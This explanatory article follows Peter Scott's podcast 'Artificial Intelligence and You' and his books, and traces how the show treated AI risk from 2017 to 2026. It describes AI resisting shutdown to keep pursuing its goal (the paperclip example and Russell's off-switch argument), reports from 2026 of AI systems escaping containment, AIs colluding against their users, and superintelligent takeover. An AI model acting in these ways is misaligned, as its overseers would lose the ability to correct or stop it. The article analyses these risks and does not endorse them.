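# Peter Scott's podcast "Artificial Intelligence and You" and its treatment of AI risk

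## Peter Scott and "Crisis of Control" before the podcast, 2017 to 2020

"Artificial Intelligence and You" is a weekly podcast on which Peter Scott, a computer scientist and coach in British Columbia, explains artificial intelligence to a general audience, usually by interviewing a guest. Scott started it in June 2020, three years after publishing a book on how AI might destroy the human race or save it. The show's attention to risk goes back to that book and to the unusual mix of work he did before writing it.

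### From spacecraft navigation to coaching

Scott studied computer science at Cambridge from 1980 to 1983 and holds a master's degree, according to his profile on SpeakerHub, a directory of public speakers. He then joined NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, where he started in the section that navigates robotic spacecraft and later moved to computing infrastructure and security.

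Biographies disagree about how long Scott worked at JPL. The publisher's biography in NetGalley's *Crisis of Control* (2017), an online listing for book reviewers, says he was there for over thirty years "as an employee and contractor". When Justin Grammens interviewed Scott in 2022 for Conversations on Applied AI's *Peter Scott*, he said it was sixteen years, and Scott replied that he had kept working for the laboratory as a remote contractor since then. Scott was probably on the staff for about sixteen years and worked for JPL for more than thirty in all. The podcast AI and the Future of Work says Scott left NASA to change careers, which can be true only of the staff job, because Simon Fraser University's *Peter Scott*, a biography from 2023 or later, still lists contract work for JPL.

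Alongside his engineering work, Scott built a second career in what he calls human development. He earned certificates in coaching and in neuro-linguistic programming, a self-help method that works on habits of language and thought. He also helped organise a 2007 convention for the centenary of the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, which drew more than 700 people.

AI brought Scott's two careers together. In the notes to his interview on The Quiet Warrior Show (2020), Scott says he saw the human race "on a collision course with AI" amid general confusion. He thought people who worked on human development could change that, but they did not know the technical issues. Having children made the matter urgent, and he decided to bring them together with people who worked on the technology. He later compared this task to the one C. P. Snow set when he complained that scientists and literary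 people no longer understood each other. This history helps explain why the book proposes a largely psychological remedy for a technical danger.

### What could go wrong with a capable machine

Nitrosyncretic Press published Scott's *Crisis of Control: How Artificial SuperIntelligences May Destroy or Save the Human Race* in February 2017. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had already warned about AI, as *Apocalypse A.I.*, a magazine column, noted a month later (Shermer, 2017). Musk had also been recommending *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. An earlier book by James Barrat had been described in terms similar to Scott's subtitle. Scientific American's review, *Our Final Invention*, summed it up as a warning that AI might "either solve all our problems or kill us all".

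Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. In Skeptic magazine's retelling, the machine has no off switch and runs out of raw material. It then uses whatever atoms are nearby, including those in people, and goes on to convert the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine acts without malice. Its makers wanted a useful supply of paperclips, but the goal they gave it was only to make paperclips and left out everything else they cared about.

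A machine that could do this would need to plan, find materials and get around people who objected. That takes something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. But Scott told Conversations on Applied AI that a machine with the general intelligence of a five-year-old "would be enough", because people know how to teach a five-year-old. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

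How quickly AGI becomes superintelligence matters a good deal. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) describes two possibilities. In a "hard takeoff", or intelligence explosion, a machine repeatedly improves itself at an exponential rate, and the change is swift and radical. In a "soft takeoff", progress is slow and incremental, and the machines stay relatively stable. The paperclip makers might notice their mistake during a soft takeoff, but they would probably not have time in a hard one.

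If people do notice and try to stop the machine, its goal of making paperclips gives it a reason to prevent them, since it will make none once it is off. The control problem is how to keep an AI system under human direction when it is more capable than the people directing it or, in the words of the notes to Artificial Intelligence and You (2020), "How do we ensure future AI remains under our control?" Failure means loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Value alignment instead means making the system pursue what people want and value, so that it would stop at a sensible number of paperclips without being forced to. The two are partial substitutes, because a well-aligned machine needs less restraining, and some mistakes in a machine's goals are tolerable if people can still correct it.

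The story ends with an existential risk coming true. Bostrom uses that term for both human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as people surviving in a condition from which they could never recover.

All of this reasoning was about machines that did not exist in 2017, and it drew on a speculative tradition. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes most thinking on alignment until about 2000 as guesswork. Alan Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines. He thought conjecture was harmless and even useful as long as writers marked it as conjecture, which seems a fair standard for a popular book.

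### The argument of the book

In August 2017, Scott explained the argument himself to Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. In VOA's *Crisis of Control* (2017), he says that people have quarrelled over dangerous technology since the atom bomb, "if not the sword", but that as technology advances, its possible effects grow and the world becomes more volatile. He derives two dangers from this.

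One is that AI will put biological weapons and other weapons of mass destruction into the hands of ordinary people. Scott's example is someone in a garage who makes a virus that kills millions. A reader commented under the article that the amateur would have to understand what the AI was telling him, get the equipment and obtain the biological material. AI helps most directly with the understanding and much less with the rest. Any one amateur is therefore unlikely to succeed, but Scott's concern remains because very few would have to succeed among a very large number of people.

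The other danger is that somebody might cause a disaster, by accident or on purpose, through the networks that connect the world's infrastructure. Scott uses the phrase of his title when discussing this danger, describing the crisis of control as "whether we can control what we create".

Earlier revolutions moved people up to more demanding jobs. Scott thinks the AI revolution will leave few such jobs to move up to, because machines will also take over work at the top, including that of chief executives, though he expects therapists and psychologists to hold out longer. He thinks machines will also learn to program and maintain machines, the work that people usually say will remain for humans, because this too is a matter of transferring knowledge. Once they learn it, he argues, they will do it so much faster that the world will change "in an instant". His argument about jobs thus leads to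 something close to the hard takeoff.

In the interview he put that moment 10 or 50 years away. Six months later he forecast a 5% chance of superintelligence by 2032, 50% by 2044 and 95% by 2059, according to the notes to *Peter Scott's Timeline For Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018), an episode of the podcast Concerning AI. Giving probabilities is more honest than giving a single date, but 95% by 2059 is a confident forecast for a technology that nobody knew how to build, and it leaves little room for the possibility that the whole line of reasoning is wrong.

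The publisher's summary includes only a promise that Scott "shows a path" through the crisis, so the details here come from his VOA interview and his speaking profile. He told VOA that people needed "a new renaissance of the study of the human heart" to deal with the machines and with anyone who might use them to wreak havoc. With enough attention and money, he said, the next revolution would be in human consciousness. The professions that heal psychological wounds would work with an ethical AI, which would help to cure diseases and ageing and might teach people something about ethics. Humans could then share the planet with "a new species of silicon beings" far more intelligent than themselves.

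In his talk summary on SpeakerHub, Scott connects this hope to the garage virus. He writes that the same advance that brings bioterrorism within ordinary people's reach might produce an AI "so ethical and compassionate that it can save us from ourselves". On this view, giving up AI would not make people safe, because they need it to protect them from one another.

The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on value alignment. It relies on a superintelligence that shares human values to save people from the terrorist, and it is doubtful whether anyone can build one. The argument also depends on timing, because a compassionate superintelligence would come too late if cheap bioweapons arrived ten years before it.

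It is also not obvious why healing people should make machines safer, beyond leaving fewer people who want to do harm. Scott's answer appears to be that AI will learn its values from us. When he revisited his first TEDx talk, from 2017, in an episode of Artificial Intelligence and You (2025), the notes listed among its themes "the part we all play in establishing the values" of future superintelligences. This is partly right, since a system that learns from human conduct will pick up some of that conduct. But a system can learn how people behave without caring about what they care about, so the paperclip machine could understand its owners perfectly and still go on making paperclips.

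### Losing control to people and losing control to machines

In this argument, people may lose control of a technology to other people, who then use it against them, or to the technology itself. In 2025, the futurist David Wood, an early guest on Scott's podcast, drew a similar distinction on his blog, dw2blog, between the traditional control problem and an "Oligarch Control Problem", the danger from the few humans who will control systems close to AGI.

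The garage virus is a case of losing control to other people, since the AI does what its user asks. Solving the control problem would not help, and might even hurt, because a perfectly obedient machine would also obey terrorists. The defences would have to be measures such as policing and limits on access, or an AI with values of its own that refuses. Scott's compassionate superintelligence would refuse, so he is asking people to give up some control over the machine in order to be safe from each other.

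The threat to infrastructure is harder to classify because the accounts differ. In the NetGalley summary, the danger is "artificial intelligences that could take over our infrastructure", so the machines end up in charge. In the VOA interview, a person sets off the disaster. This is a second case of losing control to other people if the person acts deliberately, but an accident would be closer to the paperclip story, where makers start something they cannot stop. Scott seems to have wanted the title to cover the whole range, since he also asked whether people would be able to control "the results of this technology, the technology itself".

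His publicity also confuses matters a little by suggesting that machines become dangerous when they become conscious. The SpeakerHub summary includes the line "What happens when it wakes up?", and in a talk description on Qwoted's *Peter J Scott*, a profile for journalists, AI becomes an existential risk by crossing "a threshold of awareness". Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous because it is capable and has the wrong goal, and it need not be conscious. A reader who believed the publicity might feel safe for as long as machines showed no sign of consciousness.

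### The TEDx talk of 2020

By early 2020 Scott was talking more about jobs. In January he spoke at two universities on Vancouver Island about AI and the future of employment, and in February he addressed an all-party parliamentary group on AI at the House of Lords. On 29 February he was due to speak in Surrey, British Columbia, at TEDxBearCreekPark, a local event licensed by the TED conference organisation. *Tickets to 'bigger and better' Surrey TEDx go on sale Dec. 1* (2019), a local newspaper's preview, described an event with a thousand seats and fifteen talks on the theme "A Shift in Thinking".

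Scott's talk was "How to save us from being left behind by AI". Its title suggests a less severe risk than the book's, since people who are left behind survive. An untitled summary on Qwoted fits this talk well. It begins with the claim that people check their messages every six minutes on average, followed by the question of whether technology is making them work harder and faster and a warning that this is only the start. It also quotes Scott as saying "we're not in a duel with AI – it's a partnership", one that forces people to decide what it means to be human.

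The book also discussed partnership, but as a future possibility. If people built an ethical AI, and if it became superintelligent, it could become their partner. The talk describes partnership as something that already exists. It also concerns a different loss of control, in which people can't control the pace of their working lives, rather than one in which a terrorist or runaway machine takes over. Scott later described the feeling to Conversations on Applied AI, saying that exploration is when you visit the unknown and "disruption is when the unknown visits you". In response he offers a sense of agency, which a coach can help a client find, although a coach can do much less about a misaligned superintelligence.

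Scott apparently still believed in the larger danger, since the biography he supplied for the Surrey event described humanity and AI as on a collision course. He may have judged that a general audience would listen more readily to the smaller claim. In the notes to the 2025 episode of Artificial Intelligence and You, he explains that he had long avoided going over his 2017 talk on the show because it seemed "too sensationalist". When the podcast began, less than four months after the Surrey event, its standing questions for guests, according to Simon Fraser University, were what AI is, why listeners should expect it to touch their own lives, and how they and their companies could "survive and thrive" as it did. The summary of the Surrey talk also uses the phrase "survive and thrive".

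## The podcast's first years, 2020 to 2022

Scott released the first episode of "Artificial Intelligence and You" on 22 June 2020. In its notes, Scott (2020) writes that AI is "quietly reshaping the workplace" while people attend to other urgent challenges, and that it is preparing the ground for social and economic upheaval. He says this is why he wrote "Crisis of Control", which introduces the book mildly, given that its subject is the possible destruction of the human race. He also promises subjects from the technology of AI to its philosophy, and guests from neuroscientists to science fiction authors. By episode 11, according to Podbean's episode list, *Artificial Intelligence and You*, he had interviewed a neuroscientist, a psychologist from Mensa and two science fiction writers.

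Scott released a new episode every Monday. Most ran 25 to 40 minutes, going by the lengths listed on the show's page in the podcast directory Play Podcasts, and he often split an interview across two weeks. He usually added a look at the latest AI headlines. Occasionally he did an episode alone, such as one on disinformation, or brought together a panel. In July 2022 he retold the AI news through Monty Python sketches. By episode 100, in May 2022, he had interviewed 60 guests.

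AI risk was one of many subjects the podcast covered. The Play Podcasts notes for about one in five of episodes 12 to 111 mention alignment, superintelligence, autonomous weapons or keeping AI under control. Scott discussed the control problem with Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of AI safety, as early as October 2020. That December, he and Thomas Homer-Dixon, who studies complex systems, discussed whether the world's growing complexity is itself an existential risk.

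### Audrey Tang and digital democracy

Scott's first guest was Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, whom he had met more than fifteen years earlier through open-source programming. The transcript, *Interview with Peter Scott* (2020), is dated 22 May 2020, a month before the launch. Scott split the conversation between episodes 2 and 3.

Tang argued for digital democracy on the grounds that voting tells a government very little, about four bits of information every two or four years by her estimate. Taiwan's map of face-mask supplies let people tell it much more. Someone who bought masks at a pharmacy could watch the stock on the map fall within minutes, and could call a hotline if it rose instead. Tang countered false rumours with humour. She thinks they spread because outrage makes people share before they check, and that a joke on the same subject removes the outrage if it arrives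 within a couple of hours. When a rumour that mask production was using up the material for tissue paper set off panic buying, Taiwan's premier published a picture of himself wiggling his bottom, with a caption saying that everyone has only one. A table beside it showed that the two products use different materials, and the rumour stopped spreading within days. Scott wondered how well Tang's methods would work in the United States, where showing people the source of a false story had not always changed its effect.

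Tang prefers to read "AI" as "assistive intelligence". She would hold a machine to the standards of a human assistant, who should respect your privacy, act in your best interest and be able to explain decisions made on your behalf. This is value alignment in everyday terms, and she gave a small example of how to achieve it. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brought self-driving tricycles to the park in Taipei where she held her office hours. They had designed the tricycles to carry passengers, but shoppers from the nearby flower market took them for shopping carts and asked for ones that would follow them carrying their flowerpots. Local programmers then worked on making the tricycles do that. The designers had misjudged what people wanted, but the mistake did little harm because the tricycles did not resist reprogramming.

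Near the end, Scott asked whether it was time for international treaties on the ethical use of AI and on autonomous weapons. Tang replied that social norms matter as much as treaties, because a government under no public pressure can keep to the letter of a treaty while working around it, as people do with patents. She also warned that once algorithms govern people, only those who understand the code will have real access to justice. Unless schools teach everyone to deal with such systems, she said, even the best-designed democracies risk becoming authoritarian within ten years. Citizens could lose control to other people in this way without a superintelligence.

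### Autonomous weapons

Scott returned to weapons in March 2021 with Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. Scott wrote in his notes that such weapons "are here", and he and Asaro discussed which distinctions are useful in regulating them. For instance, a treaty would have to distinguish a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, which navies have had for decades, from a drone that hunts for people. They also talked about "Slaughterbots", a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find their victims and kill them.

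*Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from the month before, gives some idea of why campaigners worry. Its topics include swarms as a possible weapon of mass destruction, the risk of escalation, the spread of the weapons to new owners, and the difficulty of identifying who launched an attack. A rifle needs someone to aim it, but a small group could release as many autonomous drones as it could afford. Scott's garage virus poses the same kind of danger, since the weapon does exactly what its owner wants. The institute also treated rules for these weapons as a way to set norms for AI in general, which is close to what Tang had told Scott.

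In June 2021 Scott discussed the engineering of autonomous weapons with Tony Gillespie, a British systems engineer who had advised United Nations meetings on a possible ban. Gillespie holds that engineers could teach an AI to obey the Geneva Convention. If so, that would answer part of the case against law-abiding armies using such weapons. It would do little to limit the weapons' spread, because terrorists would not want a version that obeys the law.

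### Two sceptics and a panel on fiction

Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, appeared in February 2021 to discuss his new history of AI. In the notes, Scott (2021) lists AI's trouble dealing with the real world and ways of judging AGI. The second part of the discussion also covered autonomous weapons and self-driving cars.

Wooldridge has since become a well-known critic of the emphasis on existential risk. Bi writes in *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, the page for a later interview, that Wooldridge believes this emphasis "has crowded out more pressing AI conversations". In the interview, Bi quotes a chapter title from the British edition of the history, "The singularity is bullshit". The singularity here is an intelligence explosion that ends with the machines out of control. Wooldridge's complaint could be justified even if the risk is real, but only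 if attention to one problem takes attention from the others. Scott's programme covered both existential risk and other AI problems, which is a small piece of evidence that it need not.

After Wooldridge, Scott interviewed Steve Shwartz, a software entrepreneur who had done postdoctoral research in AI at Yale and had just published *Evil Robots, Killer Computers, and Other Myths*. In the first part they discussed bias, the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions and other current problems with machine learning. In the second they discussed employment and common sense. Shwartz evidently wanted people to worry about existing systems instead of the ones in films.

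In June 2021, Scott marked the show's first anniversary with what he called a "lighter" pair of episodes, about AI in films. His panelists were Robert James, who teaches literature and science fiction, and Jim Gifford, Scott's publisher. All three had worked on the 2007 Heinlein convention. They discussed films from *Metropolis* and *Colossus*, in which a defence computer takes over the world, to *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*.

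Scott himself was ambivalent about such stories. In January 2022 he introduced Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher, with the words "Never mind fantasies about Skynet and Terminators". Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Three weeks later he and the novelist David Brin discussed how to restructure government so that AI could not seize control.

### Stuart Russell and the uncertain machine

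Scott interviewed Stuart Russell for two episodes in February 2022. Russell is a professor at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on the subject in 2021. In the first part, they discussed autonomous weapons, which Russell had campaigned against as the spokesman for "Slaughterbots", and then the public story of AI risk. In his notes on the podcast, Scott offers to help listeners make sense of that story's "apparently contradictory positions". Regular listeners had already heard conflicting views from Yampolskiy, who studies how to keep AI under control, and Shwartz, who had listed killer computers among the myths. In the second part, Scott and Russell discussed what it means for an AI to understand something and new research into AGI.

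Russell's main contribution to the control problem is a proposal in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Scott mentioned the book when introducing him, but the episode notes do not list the proposal among the topics. An interviewer for the Carnegie Council (2020) said Russell had been calling for "major changes in how scientists design AI systems". In the usual design, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. The physicist Sean Carroll described the problem with this design when he introduced Russell in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He said it is easy to ask for something and realise afterwards that you wanted it only within limits you forgot to mention. The paperclip makers made this mistake, and their machine then had a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

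Russell would make satisfying people's preferences the machine's only aim, rather than give it a fixed objective of that kind. The machine would begin uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

A small example shows why such a machine would accept correction. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that people will gain 10 units from its plan and a 40% chance that they will lose 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected gain is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it switches itself off, the gain is 0. If it shows people the plan and leaves them free to switch it off, they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected gain is 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The machine therefore does best by letting people keep control of the switch. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan to people, the expected value of the larger of U and 0 is never less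 than the larger of 0 and the expected value of U.

The whole advantage comes from the uncertainty. A machine that is sure its plan is good expects a gain of 10 whether or not it waits for permission, so it sees no benefit in letting people stop it, even if it is wrong.

The example also assumes that people judge the plan correctly. Suppose instead that they decide wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. The value of leaving the decision to them falls to 6 − 10*e*, and the machine does better by ignoring them if they are wrong more than 40% of the time. The machine therefore needs some idea of how often people fail to act on what they really want.

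*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that a machine may be unable to learn what people want by watching them. The paper is among the works referenced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* interview with Russell. Someone who takes a second slice of cake may want it, or may want to lose weight but lack the willpower. Either explanation fits the behaviour, and watching the person eat more cake will not show which is right. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either, because one of the simplest is that people want whatever they do, including their mistakes. Engineers would have to supply assumptions about human error. If these were wrong, the machine might conclude that a person reaching for its off switch does not want to turn it off.

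This is a serious objection, since a wrong assumption about human error could do the same damage as a wrong objective. But the proposal still has some value, because people know a good deal about their own weaknesses and could put some of that knowledge into a machine. A machine with some doubt about its goals also still seems safer than one with none.

Shwartz would presumably object to an earlier step in the argument. Judging by his title and his interest in common sense, he doubts that the machines Russell worries about are on their way, and a machine without common sense is unlikely to outwit the people who want to switch it off. That was a fair description of the systems available in early 2021. But Russell's argument is about what will happen if people build very capable machines with fixed objectives, so the fact that they have not done so yet does not refute it. Shwartz needs the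 stronger claim that people never will build them, or that they will have plenty of time to prepare when they get close.

Russell also finds the fault in systems that have no common sense. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that nudging somebody "hundreds of times a day" can greatly change their beliefs and preferences, and that people had given the algorithms that do this "a free pass for far too long". An algorithm that chooses posts to get more clicks can do this harm without understanding anything about its users. This makes it harder to separate current problems from mythical ones, because both can come from a machine that pursues the wrong objective.

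### The second book

*Artificial Intelligence and You* (Scott, 2022) takes its name and its three standing questions from the podcast. The 356-page book came out on 15 July 2022 from the publisher of Scott's first book, "Crisis of Control". Its subtitle is "What AI Means for Your Life, Your Work, and Your World", while the first book's subtitle was about destroying or saving the human race.

The publisher's description has a similar change of emphasis. It begins with a complaint about sensationalism, then lists the challenges ahead as bias, privacy, explainability, the loss of jobs to automation and "a future coexistence with superintelligent machines". Superintelligence, the subject of the first book, comes last in this list, and the word "coexistence" implies that people will survive. A profile that October, Lopez Research's *Peter Scott On Challenges and Opportunities with AI*, described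 Scott's mission as helping people "to get along with artificial intelligence", whereas in 2020 he had spoken of a collision course.

### Scott's own view in 2022

In about October 2022, Grammens asked Scott on Conversations on Applied AI how close AGI was. Scott said it was "an unknown distance off" and recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had thought it might take five years or 500. Scott had used the same range in a solo episode in November 2020, whose notes include the phrase "no one has a clue". Both statements were much less definite than his 2018 forecast of even odds of superintelligence by 2044. The change was reasonable, but it should not have reassured anyone, because a person who thinks AGI might be five years away has at least as much reason to prepare as one who expects superintelligence in 2044.

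Scott said little to Grammens about extinction. He said a growing number of serious researchers thought the larger questions needed exploring, though a developer whose model keeps misclassifying cats might find such talk overblown. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever masters AI will rule the world. He used the phrase "existential upset" to describe an upset in a company's line of business, not human extinction.

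Scott compared the public to passengers in the back of a car driven by the technology companies. He said the passengers are the most afraid because they have no control, and much of his work was about giving them some. But he also said that the drivers are heading into the unknown too, and that they find it exciting when the technology surprises them. If so, helping the public feel more in control does not make them much safer.

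Scott thought the technical evidence about AGI was mixed. AI kept doing things that people had believed would require general intelligence, as when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But it was also fragile. A little added noise could make an image recogniser mistake a poodle for an ostrich, and a program that had mastered a video game would fail if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. He said a change in this fragility would be the first sign of a path to AGI.

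He suspected that fully self-driving cars also needed general intelligence, in which case they were probably more than five years away. He thought that once investors understood this, there might be an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in the field decline. Everyone he had asked disagreed, and they turned out to be right after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

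## Existential risk and loss of control on the show, 2023 to 2026

Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, went further with a one-sentence statement whose signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

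The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction. This allowed people who disagreed about the mechanism to sign it, but left others unpersuaded. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a very large online audience, replied in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the signatories but wanted a conversation about "realistic risks".

Scott had just recorded a solo episode for listeners made anxious by ChatGPT. In its notes, which appear in Artificial Intelligence and You (2024), he promised them "realism over optimism or pessimism". In June 2023 he released an episode on his third TEDx talk, in which he argued that people increasingly fear AI because it lacks empathy. The argument is close to his first book's hope for a compassionate superintelligence. In July he said he had brought back Roman Yampolskiy because warnings like the public statements called for "an academic's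 take". That autumn he made a solo episode about the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. He also interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a founding developer of Skype who pays for much of the research on existential risk, about how to enforce limits on AI development.

### Yampolskiy's three limits

Yampolskiy, who directs a cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville, first appeared on the show in October 2020. On his second visit, he and Scott discussed the open letters, whether ChatGPT and its successors were bringing AGI closer, and Yampolskiy's new paper on the "unmonitorability" of AI. In it he argues that people cannot reliably tell what abilities an advanced system will develop until it displays them. In March 2024 he returned to discuss his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, becoming the first guest to appear three times. In the notes to the second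 half of that interview (*Guest*, 2024), Scott recalls that early warnings about the control problem "earned people some scorn from practitioners".

The book's title lists three limits of AI. Yampolskiy calls AI unexplainable because, for some of its decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. If a neural network refuses someone a loan, the complete explanation is the billions of numbers inside it and the arithmetic it did with them. A bank that shortens this to "your income was too low" leaves out details that may have affected the decision.

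Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that no person could always predict what a superintelligence would decide. A person who could do so could also make all the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which by definition is more intelligent than any person.

Uncontrollability follows partly from the other two limits, because it is hard to direct something that you can neither understand nor predict. Yampolskiy also argues, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, that controlling superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers might keep several generations of AI safe, but the systems will keep changing and meeting new situations and attackers, and people may not get a second chance after a failure.

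Yampolskiy is right that a small constant risk is fatal in the end. If the chance of a final disaster is 1% every year, the chance of one within a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and over a long enough period disaster is almost certain. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total risk stays below 2% however long people wait, so he also has to show that the risk will not shrink quickly. His reason, which is plausible but well short of a proof, is that the systems become more capable as safety research improves, so the problem grows along with the solution.

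### From no control to catastrophe

The limits on explanation and prediction do not by themselves make catastrophe likely. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Yampolskiy accepts that people might know a system's goal without knowing the steps it will take. If the goal is good, the steps that surprise people should mostly be welcome.

He needs a further argument to show that a machine people cannot control would harm them. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he compares people to squirrels, which could not describe how humans might kill them all because they know nothing of guns or traps. He says a superintelligence need not hate people to harm them. It might want to do something with the environment and not care about them, as in the paperclip story. It might also have a strategic reason to attack, since people who had built one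 superintelligence could build another to compete with it.

The comparison is better evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous than that it would almost certainly cause extinction. Squirrels have no control over humans, yet there are plenty of them, while many other species that got in the way of human plans have died out. Their fates depended on what humans wanted. Ours would depend on what the superintelligence wanted, which we can't infer from the three limits. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, Yampolskiy also has to show that people are very likely to build machines that are indifferent to them. Russell tries to avoid this outcome by proposing a machine that is uncertain about human preferences.

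Yampolskiy does describe other outcomes. He told Fridman that people might be safe but no longer decide anything, like animals in a zoo. If that future were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died.

In January 2024 Scott interviewed Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell. They discussed the calls for a slowdown and whether language models have general intelligence. Three months earlier, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had argued in Noema magazine that people would come to see the best of these models as the first examples of AGI. If they are right, AGI arrived without a catastrophe, which should reassure anyone who expected disaster as soon as machines became general. It should reassure Yampolskiy much less, because the limits he describes apply most strongly to machines far more intelligent than people.

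In December 2023, Scott discussed concerns about AI with Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had surveyed leading AI researchers in 2016, and more than nine in ten replied that superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never come. That was a reason not to worry about it arriving soon, but progress since then has weakened that reason. Scott and Etzioni also discussed Etzioni's idea of a Hippocratic oath for people who build AI. Such an oath might restrain careless or malicious builders, but it can't help well-meaning ones who don't know how to control what they have made.

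### Scott's two solo episodes

In February 2024 Scott discussed the subject without a guest in "Re-evaluating Existential Risk From AI". The 22-minute episode traces the public conversation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the hard takeoff to "p(doom)" and "e/acc". Scott calls these two labels "cryptic signatures" and sets out to explain and criticise them. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and e/acc is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

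Comparing p(doom) estimates means little, because one person's 10% may refer to extinction by 2030 and another's to any lasting disaster by 2100. Scott's own 2018 forecast at least named an event and gave dates.

Public interest then declined. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said people had begun to use AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and "stopped talking about the end of the world".

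Scott returned to the subject on 24 August 2026. In the episode notes (Artificial Intelligence and You, 2026), he compares the idea of existential risk to the Terminator because "it just keeps coming back". He again reviews how attitudes have risen and fallen, and adds recent cases in which AI systems escaped from the environments meant to contain them and some people barely reacted. He calls the situation a "slow-motion train wreck" and asks what people should do about it.

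By 2026, Scott had incidents to discuss as well as opinions. An escape that people notice and reverse is far less serious than extinction, and it shows that they still have some control. But it weakens the reply that machines are too limited to get around the people in charge of them, which was easier to believe when Shwartz appeared on the show in 2021. Scott's language had also become stronger. In 2022 he had told listeners to never mind Terminators, but by 2026 he was using the phrase "train wreck", which suggests that people can see the damage coming and are failing to prevent it.

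### Competition and what to do about it

One explanation for that failure is competition, which Scott discussed in the summer of 2025 with Dagan Shani, an independent filmmaker whose short documentary *Moloch* is about AI. In the notes in Artificial Intelligence and You (2026), Scott describes Moloch as the personification of "competition that drives us to be our worst selves". They also talked about game theory, where the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this kind of competition.

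Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or to be careful. If both are careful, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 2, because the technology is more dangerous. If only one races, it gains 4 and the careful one gains 1. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both race and each gains 2 instead of 3. This may happen even if both companies understand the danger, which would help explain why some leaders warn about AI while accelerating its development, a puzzle Scott discussed with another guest, Holly Elmore.

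The trap depends on the payoffs and on the companies' inability to make a binding agreement, so changing either could offer a way out. Craig Kaplan, the head of the AI firm iQ Company, would change the payoffs. He first appeared on the show in 2024 and returned in December 2025 to present "democratic AI", which he thinks could make superintelligence both safer and more profitable. If it did, companies would have less reason to race without safety. Artificial Intelligence and You (2025) describes democratic AI as "a kind of a hive mind of AIs" that work together safely. Scott and Kaplan also discussed how to give companies an incentive to contribute their models.

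Combining AIs could make a system safer if they check one another. Suppose each of three AIs wrongly approves a dangerous plan 10% of the time, and the plan goes ahead if at least two approve. If their mistakes are independent, the group approves the plan only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all make the same mistakes, the figure is still 10%. Models from different companies learn from much the same text by similar methods, so their mistakes will probably overlap a good deal. The AIs might also cooperate against the people they work for. Kaplan's proposal therefore seems most useful against occasional errors and least useful if most of the AIs have the wrong goals.

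Another guest, the machine translation pioneer De Kai, wants people to give AIs better values from the start by raising them like children. He told Scott in 2025 that this is the last generation of humans who will be "parenting AIs", because later AIs will learn mainly from other AIs, so people have "one shot" at it. Scott also believes that AI will learn its values from us, and De Kai's argument adds a deadline. Both views have the same weakness, which is that an AI could learn human values without holding them.

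Elmore would make the agreement binding by having governments stop the race. In his notes to her February and March 2026 interviews, Scott calls her the co-founder of Pause AI, a global movement that began in 2023. But Clearer Thinking credits the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma with founding the movement, and Connections with Evan Dawson introduces Elmore as the executive director of PauseAI US. She is best described as the founder and head of the American group.

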